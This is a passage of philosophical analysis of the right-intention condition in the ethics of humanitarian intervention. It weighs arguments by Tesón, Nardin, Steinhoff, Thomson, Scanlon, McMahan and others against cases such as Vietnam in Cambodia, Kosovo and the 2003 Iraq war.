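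The condition on opportunities is less familiar. NATO's victory let Kosovo's Albanians return home and govern themselves, which NATO could endorse, but it also gave some of them the chance to drive out Serbs and Roma. If any such unacceptable opportunity made an intention wrong, very few rescues would meet the condition, because people freed from persecution can often take revenge. The condition would be more workable if it covered only the opportunities that the intervener means to provide.

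Walzer had similarly held in 1977 that an intervener must share the purposes of the oppressed to some degree and may not hinder their achievement. Grynaviski's model goes further by applying the test to the intervener's motives.

The word "can" is ambiguous in this model, and both readings cause problems. If the group must actually endorse the motives, somebody has to find out what its members think, and people under a murderous government cannot safely say. If it is enough that they could endorse the motives, an outsider must judge what they would accept. People who expect to die tomorrow would accept almost any rescuer, including one who came for their oil. The model therefore works only if endorsing a motive means more than accepting help from someone who has it. It might be fairer to ask what the victims would say later, once they were safe and knew what the intervener had wanted, but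 nobody has that answer when the decision has to be made.

### The argument from sovereignty

Why should a requirement of any strength apply? The main argument starts from the fact that an intervener enters a country whose government has not let it in:

1. Overriding a state's sovereignty needs a special justification.
2. In a humanitarian intervention, that justification is the rescue of people from grave abuse.
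3. An intervener that does not act for the sake of the rescue cannot claim the rescue as its justification.
4. So an intervener that does not act for the sake of the rescue has no justification for overriding sovereignty.

Few people reject the first premise outright. ICISS reported that even the states most opposed to intervention generally accepted limited exceptions for extreme violence. Some liberal writers, including Tesón, think a government that murders its own people loses the protection of sovereignty, in which case there may be no sovereignty left to override. But an invasion also kills soldiers and bystanders, which needs a justification whatever we think of the government, so the argument can start equally well from those deaths.

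The second premise is true only of interveners with no other justification. India and Vietnam both claimed self-defence. If either claim was valid, that state did not need to justify its intervention as a rescue, and the argument does not apply to it. Supporters of the requirement can accept this, since a state entitled to defend itself isn't relying on humanitarian grounds. But the argument then cannot show that every intervention without a humanitarian aim is unjust.

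Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Uwe Steinhoff's *The indispensable mental element of justification* (2020) discusses a case that seems to support it. Jill has long wanted to murder Earl because she doesn't like his nose. She sees him in a restaurant and shoots him dead. Unknown to her, Earl was about to murder an innocent business rival, and only killing him could have prevented it. Most legal writers who discuss such cases deny that she acted justifiably. Under the Dadson principle in Anglo-American law, a person is justified in using force only if she knows of, or believes in, the circumstances that justify it.

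Some theorists think the facts alone can justify an act, whatever the agent believes. They would say that the killing was justified but that Jill is still guilty of attempted murder. Steinhoff finds this hard to understand, and asks what the moral complaint against her is if morality permitted what she did.

However, Jill's case supports a weaker claim than the third premise, because she did not know about Earl's plan. Suppose she had known about it and had shot him only because of his nose. She would then meet the mental requirement by Steinhoff's standard, since he thinks that knowledge of the justifying circumstances satisfies it. An intervener almost always knows about the massacre it is stopping, so if the premise means only that a state must know of the need for a rescue, hardly any real intervener fails it.

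The premise is more convincing in the case of the woman who broke her neighbour's window. Suppose she hears the child but goes straight to the desk and leaves the child upstairs. She knows about the danger, but she can't claim a rescue because she isn't carrying one out. If she acts from her grudge but also sets out to bring the child to safety, she can claim one. So the third premise is plausible if acting for the sake of a rescue means intending to carry it out. These examples don't support the stronger claim that the rescuer must also be moved by concern for the victim.

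### Measuring which aim dominates

Jeangène Vilmer objects that a dominant aim is useless as a condition because nobody can measure it. Historians may eventually rank a government's motives with the help of its archives, but when a war is about to begin, outsiders have only the government's word. He compares the intervener to someone who offers you help when you are in trouble, admits a personal interest, and insists that he came mainly for your sake, which you have no particular reason to believe.

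He thinks the commission's three signs do not help either. States that act together may simply have coinciding interests, and they will restrain one another only if their interests conflict and the weaker states have the power to resist. He points out that the United States listed 48 states in its coalition for the Iraq war, which did nothing to limit its self-interest. He also denies that the victims' support is evidence of the intervener's aims, since people can welcome an intervention undertaken for selfish reasons. He adds that the intervener usually decides what the victims think. When Saddam Hussein's statue fell in Baghdad in April 2003, CNN showed joyful Iraqis dancing, while Al Jazeera showed men upset by the American flag over the statue's face. Countries in the region follow their own interests and may sell their support.

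These are good reasons not to treat any of the signs as proof, but weaker reasons for ignoring them. A state that has to persuade others must at least explain itself, and the others can object if it later does something else. Iraq is also a less telling example than it looks, because the United States failed to persuade several of its main allies and the Security Council, and the support of many smaller partners doesn't make up for that.

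A defender of the requirement can also reply that a condition may bind people even when outsiders cannot check whether they meet it. A president deciding whether to intervene can ask himself what he would do if he could achieve the rescue or the strategic gain, but not both. He may deceive himself, but he is better placed to answer than the Security Council. The objection therefore counts mainly against using the dominant-aim version as a public test for authorising a war.

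Jeangène Vilmer would test motives for consistency instead of ranking them. He accepts self-interested motives if and only if they do not contradict the humanitarian goal, that is, as long as the intervener's interests coincide with those of the victims. This is partly an improvement, because outsiders can often see where a state's interests lie without knowing how much weight its leaders give them. But he says we must be sure that the state's political motives do not contradict the victims' interests, and we can't be if, as he also says, its real motives are inaccessible. Interests that coincide at the start of a war can also diverge later, as they may have done in Cambodia once the Khmer Rouge had fallen.

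He accepts that right intention keeps some role. In his view, calling a massacre the just cause of an intervention means that the massacre caused the intervention, which presumes that the intervener meant to end the massacre. A separate condition of right intention would only repeat this. But he also says that Vietnam acted only in self-defence when it invaded, and that people rightly call the invasion humanitarian because of its results. If so, the massacre did not cause the invasion, and Vietnam had no just cause in his sense. The older usage of Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, avoids this problem. For him, a just cause was a wrong that someone had done. A state can have a just cause of that kind and go to war for some other reason, so a separate condition of right intention would not be redundant.

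### Leaving victims to an impure rescuer

A more troubling objection is that requiring right intention could leave people to die. Suppose Vietnam's leaders wanted only a secure border and a friendly government when they invaded Cambodia in 1978. They lacked right intention on the strict, dominant and weak versions alike, and if the rescue was their only possible justification, they should not have invaded. The Khmer Rouge would then have stayed in power, and Cambodians would have kept dying. It seems monstrous to tell Cambodians that their rescue was forbidden because the rescuers did not care about them.

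Weakening the requirement reduces the number of such cases but does not eliminate them. One reply is that the requirement obliges a state to save people and to intend to do so, not to leave them to die, and a government with bad aims can comply by changing them. This reply works much better for a requirement about what the state sets out to do than for one about its motives, because a prime minister can order the army to make protecting civilians its objective but can't order himself to care about them.

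Lazar points out that an unjust war may still be a state's least awful option, which suggests another answer. Defenders of the requirement who accept this can condemn Vietnam's aims without wishing that it had not intervened. But they have then given up the claim that right intention is necessary for an intervention to be permissible, and their objection is only a criticism of Vietnam's leaders.

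Defenders of the requirement could also justify it as a rule, whatever its results in a single case. If any state may invade wherever there is a massacre and need not aim to stop it, powerful states will look for massacres in places they already want to invade. ICISS said it did not want to supply such states with "new rationales for doubtful strategic designs". Perhaps a firm requirement saves more people by preventing bad wars than die because it discourages good ones, though this would be hard to show from so few cases. Even if it is true, it supports a policy for the Security Council but does not explain why the Cambodians' rescue in particular was wrong.

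### The charge that the condition adds nothing

Even if a requirement limited to intentions survives these objections, it may be redundant. Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, in *Right Intention and the Ends of War* (2016), find problems with two ways of understanding the condition. Greg Janzen, in *A Critique of the Right Intention Condition* (2016), similarly concludes that right intention adds nothing essential to our assessment of a war and that theorists should drop it.

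On one understanding, right intention requires a state going to war to plan to achieve its just cause while keeping to the principles of just war. Purves and Jenkins reply that the condition of a reasonable prospect of success already covers this. Suppose a government has a just cause because its neighbour is massacring civilians, but plans only to seize the neighbour's ports. It is unlikely to stop the massacre, so it fails the condition. If it plans to stop the massacre by shelling towns, it is unlikely to succeed by just means. In either case we can condemn the war without a separate condition on intentions.

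*War's Ends* (2015), in the Jesuit magazine *America*, reviews a book by the philosopher James Murphy, who treats intention as a plan and distinguishes it from both motive and just cause. A state may have a just cause and still intend too little or too much. For Murphy, right intention is a proper match between concrete, legitimate goals and the military action meant to achieve them.

This shows that having a just cause does not guarantee a good plan. It does not fully answer the charge that right intention is redundant, because a plan that does too little will fail the test of success and one that does too much may be disproportionate. But it suggests that right intention comes earlier in the reasoning, since we can't estimate a war's chance of success until we know what the state is going to attempt. If Clinton's first objective in Kosovo was to demonstrate NATO's seriousness, the bombing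 was likely to achieve it within days, whether or not anyone in Kosovo was safer. A theorist who removed right intention from the list of conditions would therefore still have to ask what the state intends.

On the other understanding, a war is just only if the motives that explain the state's decision are of the right kind. Purves and Jenkins grant that this makes wars considerably harder to justify, since a state could satisfy every other condition and fail this one. But they argue that it may lead to an infinite regress. A regress threatens, for example, if a state must be moved by everything that makes its war just. One of those things is that the state has the right motives, so it must be moved by the fact that it has them, then by the fact that it is moved by that, and so on.

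A defender can probably stop such a regress by requiring only that the state be moved by the plight of the victims, and not also by its own good motives. This restriction isn't arbitrary, since the victims' plight is the reason for going to war, while conditions such as last resort only limit when a state may act on that reason. But the motive version is still as demanding as before, and it would still rule out Vietnam's intervention in Cambodia if Vietnam was moved by something else.

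Steinhoff, who answered all three critics in *Right Intention* (2018), reads the condition in a way that avoids both understandings. In his later article, he says the agent must have a justified and true belief that the other conditions for using force hold. This requirement determines how we should read the other conditions and is not an additional one.

Steinhoff considers what necessity would mean if it depended only on the facts and not on what the agent knows. Jill could have fired at the exact angle and moment needed for her bullet to hit Earl's in mid-air. She had no way of knowing the angle, but on this view her knowledge is irrelevant. For the same reason, no war against a dictator would ever be necessary. Somebody could always telephone him and recite the locations of his bunkers and his plans for the next day, which would make him very willing to negotiate. Nobody has that information,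 but someone is physically able to say the words. A theory that forbids every war on such grounds gives no guidance, so necessity has to depend on what the agent can reasonably believe.

The argument is persuasive against a theory that relies on facts alone. But an opponent could make necessity depend on the evidence available to a government, whether or not its leaders had looked at it, and their actual beliefs would again be irrelevant. Steinhoff's reading also won't satisfy anyone who wants the condition to do what Aquinas wanted, because he expressly declines to require good intentions or acceptable motives. Vietnam's leaders could meet his condition because they knew what the Khmer Rouge were doing, even if they did not care about it. An invader who used a massacre it knew about as a pretext could meet it too.

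## Judging the intention but not the motive: the dispute over Iraq

If a rescuer has to intend the rescue but doesn't have to care about the victim, we need to distinguish intention from motive. A middle position between the requirement view and the irrelevance view depends on that distinction. Its defenders hold that the intention determines what kind of act a war is, and therefore which moral principles apply to it, while the motive affects only our opinion of the leaders who chose the war. Tesón (2005) used this position in *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* to defend the 2003 invasion as a humanitarian intervention, and Nardin answered him in the same issue of *Ethics & International Affairs*.

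### Saving a man in order to torture him

The distinction between intention and motive comes from a footnote in Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Mill had written that someone who saves a fellow creature from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of being paid. J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls him out to torture him. Davies asked whether calling that rescue a morally right action made anything clearer.

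Mill answered, in a passage Tesón quotes at length, that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in his act as well as his motive, because the rescue is only the "necessary first step of an act far more atrocious" than letting the man drown. Mill held that the morality of an action depends entirely on the intention, which he defined as what the agent wills to do. The motive is the feeling that makes him will it. If the motive makes no difference to the act, it makes none to the act's morality, though it may greatly change our opinion of the agent, especially if it reveals a lasting disposition.

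### Tesón's defence of the war

Tesón adopts this distinction but defines a motive differently. For Mill it was a feeling, while for Tesón it is a further goal that the agent hopes to reach by acting. Someone who saves a stranger in order to appear in the local newspaper as a hero is not especially admirable, but his act is still a rescue and still good. A bad intention, however, can keep an act from being a rescue at all. If John frees Trevor from a slaveholder, Kevin, in order to enslave Trevor himself, he has not rescued him, though he would have if he had freed Trevor so that Trevor could repay a loan.

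Applied to Iraq, the argument runs as follows:

1. What an agent intends, and then does, determines what kind of act it performs.
2. We should judge an act by the principles for acts of its kind.
3. The coalition intended to overthrow Saddam Hussein and help the Iraqis build a democracy, and it set about doing both.
4. Freeing people from a severe tyranny in this way is a humanitarian act.
5. The coalition's wish to make the United States safer was a further goal, and therefore a motive.
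6. Motives affect how we should judge the leaders, but not how we should judge the act.
7. So we should judge the war by the principles for humanitarian intervention, whatever the leaders' motives were.

Tesón thinks liberating people means removing the tyrant, helping them set up free institutions, and doing nothing that would undo their freedom, so overthrowing Saddam would not have been enough for the third step. If the coalition had handed Iraq to an equally vicious ruler who was friendly to the West, Tesón would have denied that the war was humanitarian.

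The conclusion also leaves some questions about the war open. Tesón thinks an intervention should not do disproportionate harm, that the victims it aims to help should welcome it, and that democratic states should preferably support it. He weighs these considerations for or against an intervention, so one that fails on some point may still be justified.

He has two main reasons for leaving motives out. One is that governments have a duty to their own citizens, which Jeangène Vilmer also stressed. The other is an analogy with criminal law, which generally convicts a robber whatever his reason for stealing, though the judge may consider at sentencing that he stole to feed his children. Similarly, we can praise India for saving the Bengalis in 1971 but think less of its government if it acted to dominate the subcontinent.

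The position excludes some interventions with good results. Tesón doubts that Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia was humanitarian, because Vietnam removed Pol Pot only to impose a harsh dictatorship of its own. This goes well beyond Mill, whose tyrant plans something far worse than drowning. Tesón extends the point to plans that are merely as bad as the evil they replace. But the government Vietnam installed, unlike Pol Pot's, did not kill a fifth of the population. Someone who pulls a man out of the sea and then locks him in a cellar has wronged him and also saved his life, and we can't tell from Mill's footnote what to call that act.

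### Reasons the leaders did not give

Many critics objected that Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had mainly given other reasons for the war. Tesón answers that a justification remains valid whether or not anyone invokes it. Politicians lie, make mistakes, and choose whichever reasons will persuade the public. He imagines a man who frees a hostage and then explains that he thought the kidnapper was threatening his own life, a belief that was mistaken and unreasonable. The explanation does not justify what he did, but Tesón says the rescue was justified anyway.

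Tesón is surely right that an act does not become wrong because somebody defends it badly. But if the man's explanation is true, he acted in self-defense, and the hostage's freedom was a lucky side effect. By Tesón's own standard he did not perform a rescue, since he did not intend one. Anyone who still thinks the act was justified seems to think that the hostage's plight alone justified it, which is the irrelevance view. The example supports the middle position only if the man meant to free the hostage and then misreported his reason.

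Tesón mostly grants, for the sake of argument, that the coalition's leaders cared only about security, but he doesn't believe it. He finds two humanitarian rationales for the war in the public record. The "narrow" one is the intention to free the Iraqis from Saddam. The "grand" one is to defeat the United States' enemies by promoting liberal reform in the Middle East and eventually everywhere, a strategy he thinks the country adopted after September 2001. The strategy covered friendly governments such as Egypt's and Saudi Arabia's as well as hostile ones such as Syria's, and Bush stated it definitively in his second inaugural address in January 2005. Tesón classifies the grand strategy as a motive, because it was the further reason for liberating Iraq, but he still calls it humanitarian.

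The grand rationale fits awkwardly with the rest of Tesón's argument. If a selfish motive cannot count against an act, a humanitarian motive cannot count in its favour, and can at most improve our opinion of Bush. Tesón also wrote that if the grand strategy collapsed, the humanitarian justification would collapse with it, even though nobody can know beforehand whether a war will succeed. By October 2005, in the debate published as the Carnegie Council's *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), he thought the United States had botched the occupation and claimed only that the war was justified when it began.

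### Nardin's reply

Nardin also thinks that a humanitarian act "is defined by its intention, not by its motive", and Tesón quotes this line with approval. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether overthrowing a tyrant is a humanitarian intention.

Nardin thinks it is not. In the traditional understanding he defends, a humanitarian intervention responds to specific crimes. It aims to stop a massacre or mass expulsion that is under way, or to prevent one that is about to begin. His example of prevention is Rwanda in April 1994, when Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding the UN peacekeepers, asked for reinforcements that could have saved many people. A war to replace a bad government with a better one is a revolutionary intervention, even if the bad government has committed atrocities in the past. Nardin would keep the threshold high because outsiders should respect a country's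 domestic autonomy, and because war does so much damage that only stopping the gravest crimes can justify it.

This objection does not depend on anyone's motives. If Nardin is right about which wrongs justify intervention, even a coalition with purely good motives would have had no humanitarian ground for invading Iraq in 2003.

Nardin's next objection does concern motives. He grants that the coalition intended to overthrow Saddam, but he thinks a war fought mainly for America's sake, and only incidentally for the Iraqis, has little claim to be a rescue. He doubts that the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars out of concern for Iraqis, and he thinks such concern would have led it to fight differently. It used heavy firepower in populated areas, failed to keep order after the invasion, and abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which suggests to him that other motives drove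 the war. Courtois (2006), who builds on Nardin's reply in *La guerre en Irak peut-elle être justifiée comme un cas d’intervention humanitaire ?*, likewise says that the war was meant to protect Americans from an external threat, not foreigners from an internal one.

Tesón can easily dismiss the objection that the United States had selfish reasons for intending to free the Iraqis, because he and Nardin agree that only the intention defines a humanitarian act. The evidence about conduct is harder to dismiss, because Tesón himself writes that an intervener's actions are the best evidence of its intention. A government that intended to free the Iraqis, and not only to remove their ruler, should have planned to police the country. Abu Ghraib is harder to interpret, since soldiers can commit abuses that their government did not plan.

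Nardin's last objection is that the grand rationale would make one power the manager of world order, and it would stand even if all of America's motives were admirable. Humanitarian intervention is an exception to the rule against interfering in other states, so it makes sense only where that rule exists. A state that removes any government it considers illegitimate has replaced the rule with its own judgement, and it usually claims exemption from laws it expects others to obey. Tesón had dismissed the Security Council partly because tyrannies sit on it and one of them has a veto. Nardin replied that people need legal procedures because they disagree about what morality requires, and that any procedure will sometimes give the wrong answer. He called Tesón's position humanitarian imperialism and compared it with the justifications colonial powers gave for their rule.

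### Tesón's rejoinder

In *Of Tyrants and Empires*, Tesón (2005) denied that he would allow intervention against ordinary oppression. His threshold is severe tyranny, which he places between ordinary oppression and mass murder. He also pointed out that crimes against humanity include widespread torture, apartheid and forced disappearances, so requiring such crimes sets a lower threshold than requiring massacre. He said the coalition had taken special care to spare civilians during the invasion, and he attributed most of the later deaths to the insurgency and the operations needed to defeat it. This reply is stronger against the charge about civilian deaths than against the charge that the United States failed to provide security, because the lack of security helped the insurgency to grow.

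According to Courtois, Tesón also called the distinction between a regime's character and its crimes artificial. Tesón argued that a regime's crimes define its character, so outsiders cannot save the victims without removing the regime. Courtois replies that a regime's character and its crimes are not necessarily connected. In Somalia and Rwanda, he says, governments failed to stop massacres instigated by others. Rwanda is a poor example, because members of its government and army directed much of the genocide. Kosovo supports him better, because NATO ended the expulsions in 1999 without overthrowing Milošević, who stayed in power until he lost an election the following year.

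Tesón answered the charge of imperialism in the Carnegie Council debate by saying that if it meant the only superpower should use its might to promote democracy and freedom, "then I am a humanitarian imperialist". He thought a world with one beneficial superpower was better than a world of dictatorships in which no state dominated the rest. But there are other possibilities, and he did not explain who would correct the superpower if it chose the wrong war.

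### Intentions instead of motives or outcomes

In *Motives, outcomes, intent and the legitimacy of humanitarian intervention*, the international relations scholar Alex Bellamy (2004) had already made a more general case for judging intentions. He describes a debate between two camps. The larger camp thinks that humanitarian motives make an intervention legitimate. The other cares more about outcomes and cites Vietnam's removal of the Khmer Rouge. Drawing on the classic just-war tradition, Bellamy argues instead that the intervener's intentions are vital to the intervention's legitimacy.

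Judging the intention but not the motive is attractive because an intention to protect people, unlike a purely humanitarian motive, can coexist with a good deal of self-interest. A test of outcomes can't be applied until the war is over, and it makes legitimacy depend partly on luck. If two governments sent equally well-planned missions to stop similar massacres, and one failed because a storm grounded its aircraft, it would be odd to conclude that only the other government acted legitimately. Under a test of outcomes, Vietnam would also get the same credit whether or not its leaders meant to end the killing.

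Tesón separates intentions from outcomes less sharply. He thinks a rescue attempt that fails through clumsiness or a bad choice of means may not count as a rescue. He therefore has to argue that the coalition both intended to free the Iraqis and did free them, which was riskier in 2005 than making a claim about intentions alone.

Bellamy says he draws his position from the just-war tradition, whereas Tesón rejects the tradition's requirement of right intention as too demanding. Tesón thinks that just-war theorists usually mean by "right intention" what Mill called motive. Courtois agrees with him about the terms, and says that Mill's "intention" roughly corresponds to just cause. The match is not exact, since a state can have a just cause in Vitoria's sense without intending to act on it.

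### Two descriptions of the same war

If intentions matter to the justice of a war and motives do not, there has to be a definite line between them. The trouble is that we can move the line by describing the war differently. Here are two descriptions of what the coalition did in Iraq:

- It freed the Iraqis from a tyrant and helped them to build a democracy, because it thought that a democratic Iraq would make the United States safer.
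- It made the United States safer by replacing a hostile government with a friendlier one, because it feared another attack.

In the first description, the coalition intended to free the Iraqis, and its motive was American security. In the second, it intended to make America safer, its motive was fear, and the freedom of the Iraqis plays no part. Both descriptions fit the same orders, battles and elections. But on Tesón's view, we should judge the war as a humanitarian intervention if the first is correct and as self-defence if the second is. As self-defence, the war would probably be unjustified, since Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and was not about to attack.

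Tesón's definitions permit the second description as easily as the first. He says that an intention includes both the act and the consequences the agent wills, and the United States certainly willed its own safety. Mill's definition also supports the second description, because he defines a motive as a feeling, and safety is not a feeling.

In a footnote, Tesón suggests a way to tell an intention from a motive. Even if the United States had become no safer and the rest of the Middle East no more democratic, the coalition would still have accomplished the act it intended, which was freeing Iraq, so the wider goals were only motives.

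This test gives the wrong answer in the cases the distinction was supposed to explain. If the tyrant's enemy had run away as soon as he reached the beach, the tyrant would still have saved him from drowning, so by this test the torture was only a motive and the tyrant performed a rescue. Likewise, Trevor would have been free of Kevin even if John had failed to enslave him. A critic of the war could also turn the test against Tesón. If Iraq had never held an election, Saddam would still have been gone, so by this test democracy was only a motive and the coalition intended only his removal. The test works only if we already know where the intended act ends, which is what we were trying to find out.

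Criminal law has no general rule either. A person's further goals are often irrelevant, but sometimes they are part of the crime. Someone who breaks into a house to steal commits burglary even if he leaves with nothing. The woman who broke her neighbour's window was a rescuer or a burglar depending on what she meant to do inside. Lawyers can settle such cases because the law defines burglary, but Tesón and Nardin disagree about how to define humanitarian intervention.

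Another possible rule is to ask what would have made the coalition call off the war. In the Carnegie Council debate, Roth imagined that a group of Iraqi generals had overthrown Saddam just before the invasion, admitted the weapons inspectors and promised to be just as repressive. He was certain that the coalition would not have invaded in that case. If so, the plight of the Iraqis was not enough to explain the decision to invade. But the coalition could still have intended to free them, because people intend the means they choose as well as their ends. A man who takes a train to visit his sister intends to take the train, even though he would not have taken it if she had come to him.

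So what the coalition intended depends on which means it thought it needed. If it wanted only to disarm Iraq, it had to remove Saddam but could have replaced him with a cooperative general. But if it believed that only a democratic Iraq would make America safer, it had to intend a democratic Iraq. Tesón's best argument that the coalition intended the liberation therefore rests on the grand rationale, which Nardin criticized most heavily and which also makes the Iraqis' freedom a means to an American end.

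A better rule starts from Mill's condition that a motive is irrelevant when it makes no difference to the act. We should count as part of an intervener's intention everything it plans to do to or for the people it claims to help, including what it is prepared to do if protecting them conflicts with its other goals. Anything that doesn't affect this plan is only a motive. The tyrant's cruelty affects what he will do to the man he saves, so the torture is part of his intention. The rescuer who wants to be in the newspaper may do the same things a dutiful rescuer would do, in which case his vanity is only a motive. But if he would let go of the rope once the photographer left, his vanity affects the plan, and his readiness to let go is part of his intention. Tesón comes close to this rule when he says that a humanitarian intervener must not let conduct driven by its other motives destroy the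 liberation.

By this rule, neither description of the Iraq war is adequate, because neither covers what the coalition was prepared to do for the Iraqis after Saddam fell. It sent too few troops to keep order, which suggests that it had planned for his removal much more carefully than for their freedom. Tesón points out that the coalition could have left after removing Saddam, saving soldiers' lives and billions of dollars, but stayed and organised an election in which eight million Iraqis voted. Staying would also have suited a power that wanted only a friendly government. The election is stronger evidence that the coalition intended to free the Iraqis, since the winning alliance included parties with long-standing ties to Iran. However, the occupation authority had first proposed choosing an assembly through caucuses, and changed course after Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's most influential Shia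 cleric, insisted on a direct vote.

The rule makes it hard to leave motives out of the discussion, because we can seldom observe what a government would do if its goals conflicted, and its motives are often our best clue. A president who mainly wants a reliable ally is more likely to settle for a friendly dictator than a president who wants the Iraqis to be free.

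## The case that intentions do not affect permissibility

On the irrelevance view, neither intentions nor motives affect whether an intervention is permissible, so there is no need to settle where one ends and the other begins. What a state may do depends on the situation and on how its action would affect people. Its reasons for acting affect only how we should judge its leaders. The main arguments for this view come from philosophers writing about permissibility in general, so applying them to states takes some work.

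### The pilot and the poisoner

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines a pilot whose country is fighting off a villainous invader. His superiors have ordered him to bomb an enemy town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and he asks us whether he may. Suppose we answer that he may if he intends to destroy the factory and merely foresees the children's deaths, but not if he intends to kill the children and terrify the enemy into surrender. Thomson calls this answer a "queer performance". The factory and the children are there whatever the pilot intends, and she doubts that anyone really thinks he should decide by "looking inward".

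Her other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may surely give it to her, since she needs it to live. Thomson concludes that the intention with which someone would act is irrelevant to whether he may do so.

She derives this from the broader claim that fault is irrelevant to permissibility. Someone with a complete excuse has done wrong without being at fault, while Alfred is gravely at fault for doing something permissible.

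Alfred's ignorance complicates the example, as Jill's did when she shot a would-be murderer without knowing what he was planning. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, points out that "permissible" can mean permissible given the facts, given the available evidence or given what the agent believes. Alfred may hand over the medicine given the facts, but not given what he believes. The same is true of a loving husband who reasonably thinks the medicine is poison, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of Alfred's malice.

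### Judging an act and judging a decision

T. M. Scanlon offers an explanation of why so many people think intention matters if it is in fact irrelevant. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he says we use moral principles beforehand to work out what to do, and afterwards to criticise how someone decided. Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money. Afterwards we may say he was wrong to treat the money as a good enough reason. But if he had asked us beforehand why he should keep his word, we would have said that he had promised, not that he would be acting from greed. The act is wrong because he promised, and his greed is a flaw in how he decided.

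Scanlon explains terror bombing in the same way. He assumes that soldiers in war may use deadly force only for a military objective, and only if they take care to spare civilians and do no harm out of proportion to the objective. Destroying a munitions factory is a military objective, but frightening civilians is not, even if it would shorten the war. A raid that only kills civilians therefore has no justification, whatever the pilot intends. A raid on the factory that also demoralises the population is permissible if it would be permissible as a raid on the factory alone.

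He did not claim to have shown that intention never makes an act wrong, and was unsure whether a general argument could show it. Markoč (2016) later defended the stronger view that an intention is never in itself a reason why we may or may not act.

McMahan thinks the pilot example is unfair to the view that intentions affect permissibility. People who want to act rightly usually work out what they may do before they form an intention, so they have no intention yet to examine. But a pilot who already intends to kill the children can ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and we can tell him that he may not.

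He also discusses an example of Scanlon's that avoids the problem of ignorance. A woman hates a man who is in mortal danger and would be happy to see him die. But his heir is her opponent in an election and would spend the inheritance on the campaign, so she saves him. She knows what she is doing, and it is hard to believe that she ought to have let him die.

McMahan agrees that she may save him, and thinks people who consider intention relevant can agree too. They can forbid her to act for a wrongful reason without requiring her to act for the best one, and wanting an opponent to have less money is not wrongful. Similarly, someone who refrains from stealing only because he fears prison has done nothing wrong.

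This concession removes much of the dispute about mixed motives, because many of states' reasons for intervening are self-interested but not wrongful. India's wish to send ten million refugees home was no more wrongful than the woman's wish to win her election. The remaining dispute is about interveners with a wrongful aim, such as subjugating the country they enter.

### A selfish intervener with a good plan

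Thomson also describes a doctor who dislikes her dying patient. The patient wants the only drug that will relieve his pain, though it will also kill him, and the doctor gives it to him while relishing his death. Her motive is vile, but as Scanlon puts it, the patient should not have to wait for a doctor with better intentions.

People facing a massacre can't wait for an army with better motives. Suppose two governments could each stop a slaughter that threatens 50,000 people. They would send the same troops with the same orders, expect to kill the same 500 bystanders, and leave on the same date. One would act out of pity and the other to weaken a rival. If intentions don't affect permissibility, either government may intervene, provided the abuse is grave enough and force is necessary, proportionate and likely to work. The second would deserve less credit, and the people it saved might owe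 it less gratitude, but its intervention would still be permissible.

The example depends on the plans being identical. A government that wanted to weaken its rival would probably destroy more of the rival's army and stay longer. The irrelevance view can condemn that war because the extra destruction would not be necessary for the rescue. Applying the view therefore still requires knowing what a state plans to do. If "intention" means only the plan, defenders of the irrelevance view and those who would judge an intervention by its intention may agree about most wars. They disagree when a state with a wrongful aim adopts a plan that would be acceptable from any other state.

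McMahan offers another way to handle such a state. In his example, a commander can send one of two pilots on a justified raid against a factory beside a hospital. The well-meaning pilot would probably miss the target or be shot down. The skilled pilot would hit it, but his only motive would be to kill the children in the hospital. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, even though that pilot will act impermissibly, because we are responsible mainly for our own intentions. Walen likewise argues that even if we may encourage an act whatever the agent's intent, it doesn't follow that the agent may perform it whatever his intent.

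If they are right, other states could have stood aside in 1979, or even helped, while holding that Vietnam's leaders acted wrongly. That answers part of the objection that requiring right intention leaves victims to die. But leaders who can see no reason to invade except conquest would still be forbidden to do so. McMahan would say they should deliberate further until they recognize a better reason. According to McMahan, Scanlon doubts that people can choose what to see as a reason.

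Both sides also tend to treat a humanitarian aim as either present or absent, which is too crude. One government might go to war for the victims alone. Another might fight for its own reasons but accept extra casualties to protect them, and a third might only avoid making things worse for them. A war of rescue also needs more justification than a war of self-defence, because the justification has to overcome the invaded state's reasons for defending itself. An account of right intent should therefore allow for degrees of humanitarian commitment and not assume that intention affects permissibility in the same way in every war.

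### Starting from the victims

*Saving Strangers* (Wheeler 2000) defends a related position by studying the motives, justifications and outcomes of past interventions. Wheeler's conditions focus on the victims. There must be a supreme humanitarian emergency, and force must be a last resort, proportionate, and highly likely to achieve a positive humanitarian outcome. He does not require humanitarian motives. Other motives disqualify an intervention only if they, or the means the intervener chooses, undermine the humanitarian outcome.

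By this test, India's 1971 intervention qualifies even if India fought mainly to divide Pakistan. Defeating the Pakistani army served that aim and also ended the killing, so the strategic motive did not interfere with the rescue. Vietnam is a harder case because it denied overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, let alone doing so for the Cambodians' sake. Wheeler still counts the intervention as justifiable, because removing the regime was the way to end the slaughter. In the title of his chapter on Cambodia, he asks whether other governments' response was a "triumph of realism over common humanity".

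Whether Vietnam's motives undermined the outcome depends partly on when we look. The invasion soon ended the mass killing, but years later Cambodians still lived under the government Vietnam had installed. This was an enormous improvement on life under Pol Pot, but not on what a less ambitious intervener might have left behind. Pol Pot's rule seems the right baseline for deciding whether the invasion was permissible, while the less ambitious intervention is a more useful baseline for deciding how long Vietnam could stay.

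France's intervention in Rwanda in 1994 shows how motives might disqualify a rescue. France had armed and trained the army of the government whose officials directed the genocide. In June, more than two months after the killing began, it sent troops with the Security Council's approval and set up a protected zone in the south-west. The troops saved thousands of people. But after finding Tutsi survivors in the hills of Bisesero, they left them unprotected for three days, and many organisers of the genocide escaped through the zone into Zaire. France may have held back out of loyalty to an old ally, in which case its motives made the outcome worse. If its soldiers instead misunderstood what they had found, the failure is weaker evidence about France's motives, though the outcome was just as bad for the people who died.

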